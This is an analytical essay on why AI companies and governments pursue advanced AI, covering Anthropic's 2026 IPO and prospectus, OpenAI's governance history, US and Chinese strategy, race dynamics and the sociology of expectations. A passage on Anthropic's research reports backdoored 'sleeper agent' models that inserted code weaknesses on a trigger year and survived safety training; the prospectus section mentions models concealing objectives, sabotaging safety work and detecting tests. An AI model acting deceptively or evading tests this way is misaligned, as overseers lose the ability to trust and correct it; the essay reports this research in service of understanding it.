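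This motive tends to increase the number of builders. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) recounts that five years later, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, disillusioned with its approach to safety. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023 because he no longer trusted OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, left to start Safe Superintelligence the following year. Each of them may have been right about the company they were worried about, but the result was five organisations trying to build superintelligence instead of one.

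### The argument for building what one fears

Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Few people would work on any other product with odds like that. The reasoning that leads someone with this belief to build AI anyway has four premises:

1. Someone will build it whether or not we do.
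2. It matters who builds it.
3. A company can influence how it is built only from the frontier.
4. The good that a careful company does there outweighs the harm of making everyone go faster.

*Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, is the fullest statement of the case. It relies on all of the premises, though it doesn't present them in this order.

Developers argue that someone will build superintelligence anyway. Critics reply that this is true largely because the developers believe it. If five companies each build it only because the other four will, none of them has shown that it was inevitable. A developer can answer that it controls only its own decision. If Anthropic's founders hadn't started the company in 2021, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would still have been training large models. This is a good answer for a small company but a weaker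 one for a leader, which could delay the frontier by stopping and would have unusual influence over governments considering a general halt. The argument also leaves out timing. Even if superintelligence is certain to arrive, it could arrive in 2030 or in 2050, and twenty more years of safety research might matter more than which company finishes first.

**It matters who builds it.** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that the builder's good intentions would make no difference because no one knows how to control a superintelligence. Anthropic says in *Core Views* that nobody yet knows how hard the problem is, and it describes three possibilities. Safety might be fairly easy, in which case the main dangers are misuse and disruption. It might be difficult but solvable with a lot of work, and a careful developer could make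 the greatest difference in this case. Or it might be practically impossible, and Anthropic would then see its job as collecting the evidence and warning others so that the world could stop.

That is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, provided that the company would raise the alarm. The evidence for the impossible case is unlikely to be clear-cut, and it would reach people whose jobs, shares and life's work depend on it being wrong. A related objection is that competition makes builders more alike over time. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that Google went public with the motto "Don't be evil". Within about seven years, the Federal Trade Commission had accused Google of deceiving consumers about their privacy, and in another privacy case Google paid a then-record civil penalty of $22.5 million. It settled both cases without admitting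 wrongdoing.

**Influence requires being at the frontier.** Anthropic argues that large models behave in ways that small ones do not, so safety researchers need large models to study. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* gives an example from 2023, when Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was planning a version of Claude with an open goal of being helpful and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would remove the deception. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan suggested that simple deception might disappear just because it was inefficient. Hubinger worried that if it did, the reason might only be that they hadn't made the model deceptive enough.

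He and his colleagues published a related experiment in January 2024, using models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. That supports Anthropic's claim that size matters. But the experiment required access to a large model, and researchers can get that without working for a company that sells one. Some developers publish their models' weights, and METR has done useful work inside Anthropic without building models itself. The best reply is that developers decide who gets this access, and if every frontier developer were indifferent to safety, outsiders might get very little.

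A frontier developer can also set an example. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar ones within nine months. A think tank could have proposed the same policy but would have had no model to apply it to. Big Technology reports that Amodei hopes Anthropic's size will help him influence the industry's direction. This makes commercial success part of the safety plan, so the company can justify almost any successful product as a contribution to safety.

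A careful company makes the world safer by joining the race only if its care reduces the risk by more than the added competition increases it. For example, if the chance of catastrophe were 20 per cent when a careless company built superintelligence first and 14 per cent when a careful one did, a careful company with a one-in-three chance of beating its careless rivals would lower the overall risk to 18 per cent. But if the extra competition made every company hurry, and this added 3 percentage points to the risk whoever won, the total would be 21 per cent, higher than if the careful company had stayed out. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows that a company can be more careful than its rivals and still increase the risk by joining them.

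In 2023 Anthropic took this objection seriously. *Core Views* said that the company generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. It also said that Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only when the gap to other public models had narrowed. As the company has grown, the claim that it avoids pushing the frontier forward has become much harder to defend. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and Mowshowitz finds that its share prospectus includes a plan to use AI to speed up AI research. Its defenders can still say that the race was already under way and that customers would otherwise have gone to a less careful company.

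### Why an expensive decision is better evidence than a mission statement

Someone who sincerely believes this argument will act much like someone who wants to get rich. Both will hire the best researchers, buy as many chips as they can and try to release the best model. So most of what AI companies do is poor evidence about their motives, because useful evidence has to be more likely under one motive than under the other.

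Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to care mainly about its mission or mainly about profit. The table uses invented numbers to show how much three observations should change that view.

| Observation | Chance if the mission comes first | Chance if profit comes first | Updated chance that the mission comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company says it wants to benefit humanity | 95% | 90% | 51% |
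| It races to build a better model | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| It turns down a large contract on principle | 40% | 10% | 80% |

The mission statement barely changes the estimate because it costs nothing and helps with recruitment, so companies will make one whether or not they care only about profit. Turning down the contract changes the estimate a lot because a company that cared only about profit would usually sign. Even then, the observer has to ask what the company got in return, since a refusal that wins more customers than it loses serves as advertising. The observer should also measure the cost by what the company expected at the time, because it may not have foreseen how expensive the decision would be.

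Private writing such as a diary is also better evidence than a press release, because the writer has less reason to impress anyone. Companies rarely let outsiders read it unless a court makes them.

### Money and control at OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made a lot of private writing public. He had given the nonprofit about $40 million, and he accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. The case went to trial in April and May 2026. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

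The early emails suggest that the founders' fear of Google was real. Musk told the others in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and he pressed them to pay whatever it took to recruit good researchers. Altman's email of May 2015 is weaker evidence. He was pitching to Musk, a rich man who already feared Google, so Altman would have had reason to write it whatever he believed.

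By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed, and they discussed setting up a company. OpenAI says that Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. That September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that his terms could leave him with absolute control over AGI. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, which he feared Hassabis might create, and said it made no sense to set up a structure that could let him become a dictator. In the same message they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and how AGI fitted in with his political goals. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying a nonprofit. A few months later he favoured attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and he left the board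 in February 2018.

Brockman's diary from the same months shows that he was thinking about money too. He asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars. He also wrote that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would be a lie if they became a company three months later. OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had picked out damaging lines and left out the context, which was a negotiation with someone who was demanding control. The context matters, and a person can think about getting rich while believing in his work, but the entries are hard to reconcile with the idea that the founders didn't care about money.

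In these documents, nearly everyone involved thought the technology would be safest under his own control, or at least out of the others' control. Their worry about it falling into the wrong hands seems to have been sincere, but it also gave each of them a respectable reason to want power.

Money later changed OpenAI considerably, although it never renounced its mission. In 2019 it created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. In October 2025 the company removed the cap and became a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the power to appoint the board. OpenAI's tax filings once described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to generate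 financial return. The filing for 2024 omitted both the word "safely" and the clause about financial return.

Anthropic's wording has changed less. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that in its 2021 incorporation papers, Anthropic promised to develop AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions replace this with humanity's "long term benefit", but both wordings include the word "responsibly".

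OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control of the company, but it had already tried to remove Altman and failed. In November 2023 the board dismissed him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever, a board member, later testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the independent directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within a week. Many employees presumably thought the board had made a mistake, but they were also waiting to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale depended on the company's survival.

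### What Anthropic tells its investors

A company selling shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus, and it can be sued if it misleads buyers or omits an important risk. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, therefore carries more legal weight than an essay by its chief executive. The form uses the term "Company Purpose", meaning developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, 42 times in 318 pages, by the Los Angeles Times' count. Anthropic also says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve this purpose.

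In their IPO letter, Anthropic's seven founders call AI one of the most consequential technologies in human history. They say it could speed up science, raise growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. They also name four kinds of danger, which Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) lists as misuse, loss of control, economic disruption and abuse by authoritarian governments.

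About 94 pages describe risks to the business. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. Anthropic says its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives. No single insurer could cover the worst accidents, and perhaps the whole insurance industry couldn't either. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic also conceded in an earlier draft that a model might notice when it was being tested, which limits what any test can show.

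Readers disagree about how candid Anthropic's prospectus is. Nolan calls it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen from a company preparing to go public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down a good deal, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most safety problems as ordinary engineering. He suspects that the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal business. The two judgements rest on different comparisons. The prospectus is frank for a software company, which nobody expects to mention extinction at all, but a reader would not guess from it that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has put the odds at 10 to 25 per cent.

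The warnings are also weaker evidence of conscience than they seem. Disclosing a risk helps protect a company from shareholders who later claim they weren't told, so Anthropic would have disclosed this one even if it cared only about profit, given how often its chief executive had already discussed it in public. An extinction warning can also work as advertising, because it implies that the product is very powerful. Still, Anthropic did choose to say more than it might have, since SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted only about 38 of 277 pages to risks of all kinds.

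Anthropic's pitch to investors includes its argument for building a technology it considers dangerous. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reports that the company says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, even though more powerful AI is more likely to behave in dangerous ways. Anthropic hopes to build "Powerful AI", which would outdo top human experts in nearly every mental field and run for weeks with little supervision. In the draft, it offered investors "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings".

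### Has Anthropic's mission cost it anything?

The clearest case is Anthropic's dispute with the American military. Anthropic's rules forbid customers to use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's request to use them for any lawful purpose, which would have included both. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a risk to national security. According to the prospectus, the Pentagon also suggested that it could force Anthropic to drop its limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to help with national defence. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked for a rehearing.

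Anthropic says that its position has cost it revenue. The loss doesn't seem to have been crippling, since revenue in the third quarter was more than twelve times what it had been a year earlier. The refusal may also have won it admirers among customers and researchers. Still, Anthropic could not have known in February how far the government would go, and a company thinking only of profit would probably have found wording that let it sign. The founders write that Anthropic already works with federal agencies and American allies in areas including intelligence collection, so it has not rejected government work in general. The episode is therefore evidence for two specific limits, but it is little evidence about the rest of the company's mission.

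Anthropic also gave up a lot, at least in hindsight, by holding Claude back in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became a household name, while Anthropic had a comparable model that the public could not use. But Anthropic may not have thought it was giving up much, because nobody foresaw how popular a chatbot would be. Its founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. That will be strong evidence against simple greed once they have done it, though it would not rule out a wish for influence.

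Anthropic's spending on safety, however, fits its stated aims less well. Hindustan Times reports that safety took up about 6 per cent of the company's research computing in a sample week in July chosen by Anthropic. That is a small share if the company builds frontier models so that it can study how to make them safe. Anthropic could fairly reply that safety research may need more people than chips, that the week may have been unusual, and that the other 94 per cent keeps it at the frontier, where it says the research has to happen. But the last reply could be used to excuse almost any figure. The draft prospectus gave no figure, and said only that safety work was resource-intensive, with unclear returns, and had to compete with other uses of limited funds.

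Anthropic's founders have also made sure that shareholders can't force them to put profit first. They jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, and they keep it until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of experts in AI safety and public policy, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors usually pay less for shares with no power, so this arrangement is some evidence that the founders want more than a high share price, though founders who wanted control would have set up something very similar.

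The trust is meant to check the founders' power. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he thinks it looks well suited to ordinary corporate governance but less so to AI safety. Nobody knows what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had strayed from their stated aims and tried to use their majority on the board. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him from returning after they used it.

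CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering. Amodei promised that day to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems were safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. He said the money would strengthen the company's resolve.

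Having plenty of cash might make it easier for Anthropic to pause, because it could afford to delay a product. But Anthropic has also promised to buy or lease about $895 billion of computing power and other infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its cash at the end of September and the proceeds of the share sale would together cover roughly a quarter of the total. Anthropic cannot cancel several of the largest contracts, so it must pay for the chips whether it uses them or not. It could probably survive a pause of several months. A pause of several years, which *Core Views* would seem to require if safety proved impossible, would leave it owing hundreds of billions of dollars for machines it had decided not to use.

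## What do governments want from advanced AI?

Most official AI strategies aim to speed developers up, although a government could order the long pause that Anthropic would struggle to afford. Japan, Britain and the United States made similar large bets in the 1980s. Current plans mix four aims: military advantage, economic growth, independence from foreign suppliers, and influence over the standards that other countries adopt. These aims sometimes conflict, and a government can pursue all of them without building a superintelligence.

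### Four aims in the official texts

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration calls on the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively and tells intelligence agencies to collect information on frontier AI projects abroad. It wants contracts that give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency, and data centres that can withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. The introduction predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will reap "broad economic and military benefits", though the government's *AI Action Plan* web page uses "security" instead of "military".

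China's State Council stated a similar aim eight years earlier. Its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of 2017 calls AI a new focus of international competition and proposes using it in military command, simulation and equipment.

Both governments also expect AI to make them richer. The White House predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance, all at once. Yet, like Narayanan and Kapoor, it thinks AI is held back mainly by large organisations' slow adoption rather than by a lack of good models. It also promises that AI will complement American workers without replacing them, which is hard to reconcile with the plans of companies that hope to sell AI to do work employers now pay people to do.

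The most ambitious American programme for growth focuses on science. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order Trump signed in November 2025, compares the effort needed to the Manhattan Project. The mission aims to double the productivity of American research, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Trump told the department to pool federal computers and scientific data on one platform, train models on them, and let AI agents test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges, in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to try to show that the platform could work on one of them.

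The Genesis order resembles the Manhattan Project mainly in its rhetoric. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion at the time, more than $30 billion in today's money, on a single weapon. The Genesis order covers many fields, makes the work depend on funding from Congress, and sets no goal of building AGI.

China's growth targets are more specific. Its 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Under the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council aims for more than 70 per cent penetration of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Officials could meet these targets with ordinary software, depending on what they count as an agent.

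The American and Chinese governments want different kinds of technological independence. The White House wants to bring chip factories back to the United States and keep Chinese equipment out of American data centres. China has the harder task, because the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them since 2022. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

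A country's independence can require other countries to depend on it. The White House wants to keep allies from coming to rely on China by selling them a complete package of American chips, models and software, which would make them rely on the United States instead.

Selling the whole package also helps with the fourth aim, because countries that build on American technology tend to adopt American standards. The White House complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. One reason it supports models that anyone can download is that they could become global standards. China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which might be based in Shanghai.

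These aims conflict in chip export policy. Selling processors to a Chinese company earns money for an American supplier and keeps the buyer tied to American technology, but the buyer could use them to train a model for the Chinese army. The United States has alternately tightened and loosened its export rules, partly because officials weigh these effects differently.

### Does Beijing want AGI?

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI before China does. It is less clear whether China is trying to develop AGI first.

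Some evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. William Hannas and colleagues at CSET have described state-backed research in Wuhan that aims at general intelligence by routes other than large language models. Liang Wenfeng says DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and the head of Alibaba has said his company's goal is superintelligence.

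But the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot. Most of the AI Plus policy concerns factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI should be strongly oriented towards applications. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, argued that year that there was little evidence of a Chinese state race to superintelligence, and that Americans were using the idea to justify their own race.

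China's spending also suggests that it is not running a crash programme. Alibaba's 2025 plan was to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud over three years, less than Amazon planned to spend in four months of 2026. A chip shortage could explain part of that gap, so low spending is weak evidence about what China would do if it could buy chips freely. On the public evidence, the Chinese state mainly wants AI to be widely used, while some Chinese companies want to build AGI. The government could change course quickly if those companies got close to AGI.

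### How much are governments spending?

The European Union wants to reduce its dependence on American and Chinese technology. It also has unusual influence over standards, because its AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU. Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) says the country should develop AI itself rather than rely on AI made elsewhere, and the government has set up a Sovereign AI Unit to back domestic companies. The United Arab Emirates wants an economy that depends less on oil. It is building a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, but it needs American permission to import the chips.

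| Government | Programme | Sum | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CHIPS Act incentives (2022) | $39 billion | Chip factories |
| United States | Pentagon request for autonomous systems, 2026 | $13.4 billion | Mostly drones |
| China | Third national chip fund (2024) | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | Stakes in chip companies |
| European Union | InvestAI (2025) | €200 billion | Computing and AI companies; €150 billion is private money |
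| United Kingdom | AI funding in the 2025 spending review | £2 billion | Computing power, Sovereign AI Unit |
| United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi digital strategy, 2025–27 | 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) | AI and cloud services in government |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since some are budget requests and others are amounts governments hope to attract from investors. The table also leaves out secret programmes and much ordinary research funding. Even so, the sums in it, most of them spread over several years, total less than half of the $755 billion that five American companies planned to spend in 2026. Governments have more influence through permits, export rules and military contracts than through their own money.

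### Would the first superintelligence give a lasting advantage?

Some strategists think all these aims would matter much less than being first to build a superintelligence. It could design new weapons, break into an enemy's computer networks and speed up every kind of military research. The only state with one might pull so far ahead that nobody could resist it. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage.

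*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, takes seriously the possibility that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and compares such a state to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI until he left to lead Meta's superintelligence laboratory soon after the paper came out. To dominate in this way, a state would have to keep its lead and turn it into power, and its rivals would have to fail to copy or sabotage the system in time.

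A country that leads in advanced AI may not keep its lead for long. The United States had the only atomic bombs for just four years, partly because Soviet spies had copied the American design. The American lead in AI is shorter. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023.

A short lead could matter if AI research became much faster. Suppose automation triples the pace of progress in the leading country, and its rival reaches the same point seven months later. In those seven months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 21 months at the old pace. The argument for a lasting advantage therefore depends heavily on an intelligence explosion. Without one, the leader would not have got much further by the time its rival reached the same point.

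A state that leads in AI may not be able to turn its lead into power over its rivals. The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. Superintelligence might be easier to use than nuclear weapons, because a state could break into networks or outproduce its rivals without threatening to destroy a city. But new weapons need factories and testing, which take time even if the designs are perfect.

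A rival with nuclear weapons would be especially hard to coerce. Even if a superintelligence designed defences with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, three of 300 would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be only about 5 per cent. The leading country would need nearly perfect defences, or a way to disable the weapons before launch, and enough confidence in either to risk its own cities. It would also need to control the superintelligence, which nobody yet knows how to do.

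Rivals might steal a state's most advanced model, since its weights are a file that someone could copy, or they might attack the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state close to superintelligence should expect sabotage, first with spies and cyberattacks on training runs, and if necessary by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If every state expects sabotage, they reason, none will make an all-out attempt. They therefore oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI, which China would probably notice and feel compelled to stop.

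This kind of deterrence looks shakier than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. A state that wanted to prevent superintelligence would have to strike before it existed, based on a forecast about somebody else's software. It might strike too late, or strike too early and start a war over an ordinary model. Sabotage may also only delay development. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

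### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the more powerful superintelligence would be, the more reason states would have to race for it, but also the more dangerous the race would become. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage, its rivals would have good reason to fear the attempt to build it, and might go to war over it. A race would also leave less time to learn how to control it. If the winner did keep control, a few officials or executives would hold enough power to threaten democracy at home.

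They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. The table uses invented numbers to show how good each outcome is for the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 1 |

Racing alone scores less than joint restraint because of the risks of war and loss of control. With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that China will too. If being beaten scores −6 instead of 0, that threshold rises to 87.5 per cent. Good intentions would be unlikely to give the United States that much confidence, so an agreement would need a way to check what happens in data centres.

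The argument also depends on how officials judge the risks. An official who thinks superintelligence will be easy to control and that China won't attack might score racing alone at 5, which makes racing better whatever China does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman would reply that this official hasn't taken the idea of a decisive advantage seriously, because China would have a strong reason to attack. They seem right about war, but their reply doesn't settle how hard superintelligence would be to control.

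### Can talk of a race do harm?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. When a government describes AI as a contest with one winner, other governments become more suspicious and have less reason to discuss shared risks. Caution also starts to look like conceding the contest. Some of these governments may then start to race, which gives them an incentive to skimp on safety.

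This argument is based on how people tend to behave rather than on a measured effect, but it has a worrying precedent. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" that supposedly favoured the Soviet Union. By late 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had only a small number of intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States. The United States still built about a thousand new ones, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

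Talk of an AI race has become official policy in Washington since 2018. The White House opens its Action Plan by declaring a race for global dominance and compares it to the space race. Rivalry with China over trade and Taiwan would exist without this language, and the chip restrictions probably would too, so it is hard to say how much harm the language does by itself. It does make it harder for an American president to explain why he is discussing AI safety with Beijing.

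### What has happened since September 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government's account, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks an "AI Dialogue". A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing respected the wording America had chosen.

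Trump signed an order on 29 September that tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name is confusing because it does not refer to machines that far exceed human ability. For now the two terms mean the same thing in law, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains, so a government chatbot counts as super intelligence. Officials had until late November to propose a new definition, which only Congress could put into law.

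On the same day, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Trump called this self-policing. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force to keep America in the lead, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to run it. In November the Justice Department created a task force against foreign states and criminals who might tamper with American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge of the Super Intelligence Force suggests that the administration sees AI largely as a security matter, even though it leaves most safety decisions to companies.

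Trump has been lukewarm about the talks with China. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, he told reporters after the September summit that the leaders had not spent much time on the subject, and that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because America was far ahead. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about this suspicion, though Trump may also have been appealing to voters at home.

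US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described more ambitious plans on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. China threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

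At that meeting, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold it back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. Xi's position is easier to take because China is behind, and slower progress at the frontier would give its companies time to catch up. His concern about safety may still be sincere, but this advantage helps explain why Trump distrusts it. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

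A channel for reporting AI incidents could be valuable even if both countries keep racing. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid without orders, Washington could quickly explain that it was an accident, and Beijing would have less reason to treat it as an attack. But neither government would learn from such a warning what the other is training. The kind of restraint Katzke and Futerman describe would require inspections or some other way to check this, and the September commitments on AI include neither.

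## How do expectations bring in money and steer research?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so investors and governments that fund efforts to build one are acting on what they expect. Sociologists use "expectation" to mean a publicly shared statement about a technology's future that changes what people do now. If the head of a laboratory says on stage that AGI will arrive in 2030, and this leads a fund to buy shares and a student to change her thesis topic, the statement is an expectation, even if 2030 passes without AGI. A programmer's private belief in the same date is only an opinion because it isn't publicly shared and doesn't change what other people do.

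In *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), Brown and Michael argue that promises are crucial before a technology reaches the market, when nobody can yet show that it is useful but someone has to keep paying for it. Brown later co-wrote *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) with the Dutch innovation scholar Harro van Lente. The title of this journal editorial is now the field's usual name.

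### How a promise becomes a requirement

The central claim of van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993), is that promises turn into requirements. This can happen at several connected levels, including worldwide contests such as the one over high-definition television. The process has four steps:

1. Someone makes a promise about a technology, and enough people find it plausible to act on it.
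2. They turn the promise into a shared agenda, a list of problems to solve on the way to the promised future.
3. The items on the agenda become requirements. Researchers who work on them no longer have to justify the choice, while those who ignore them do.
4. Funders protect the required work from tests it would otherwise fail, such as making a profit within two years.

If the protected work produces results, people use them to support larger promises, and the cycle starts again.

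Van Lente saw this happen in membrane technology, which filters liquids and gases. Engineers at conferences wanted to know what Shell was planning and how far companies in California had got. They worried more about missing out than about any particular problem that membranes might solve. Each company's efforts then convinced the others that the field was real. One interviewee told van Lente that membrane technology must be important, because someone from a university was now writing its history.

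AGI has followed a similar path. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published evidence that language models improve predictably as they get larger, and ChatGPT's success two years later persuaded many more people that this would continue. Developers then set out to collect more data, buy more chips and train bigger models. By 2025 a technology company without a huge cluster of chips had to explain why to investors. OpenAI had already had years in which it was shielded from the need to earn money, and its results helped to justify the next, much larger round of spending.

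Van Lente's account describes how a promise gains support. A true promise would gain it in much the same way, so none of this implies that the promise is false.

### Why investors need stories

A casino can calculate its odds from millions of past spins of the wheel, but an investor in AGI has no such record. The economist Frank Knight called the first kind of situation risk and the second uncertainty. He thought profit depends on uncertainty, because competitors would quickly bid away any gain that everyone could calculate.

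Beckert (2019), in *The power of expectations*, argues that investors decide with the help of stories about the future, which they treat as true for the time being. The stories have to be plausible but need not be accurate. A start-up often asks for money to create the product it describes, and its business plan gives detailed sales forecasts for a market that doesn't exist. Start-ups therefore compete largely on how convincing their stories are. Beckert, a sociologist at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies, mentioned AI as a current example three years before ChatGPT came out.

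Spreadsheets don't much change the role of expectations in investment decisions. Beckert's earlier paper *Imagined Futures* describes calculations made under deep uncertainty as "tranquilizers" that help people act when they can't know the outcome. The calculations also give an investment committee a respectable reason for its decision. This may be too harsh on calculation in general, since a spreadsheet can show that a plan fails even on its own assumptions, but it can't establish how likely AGI is.

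Investors don't have to believe the story themselves. A fund that privately expects a company to fail can still make money by selling its shares to someone more hopeful. Beckert notes that a story is just as effective when people only believe that others believe it. High valuations are therefore weaker evidence of sincere belief in AGI than they seem.

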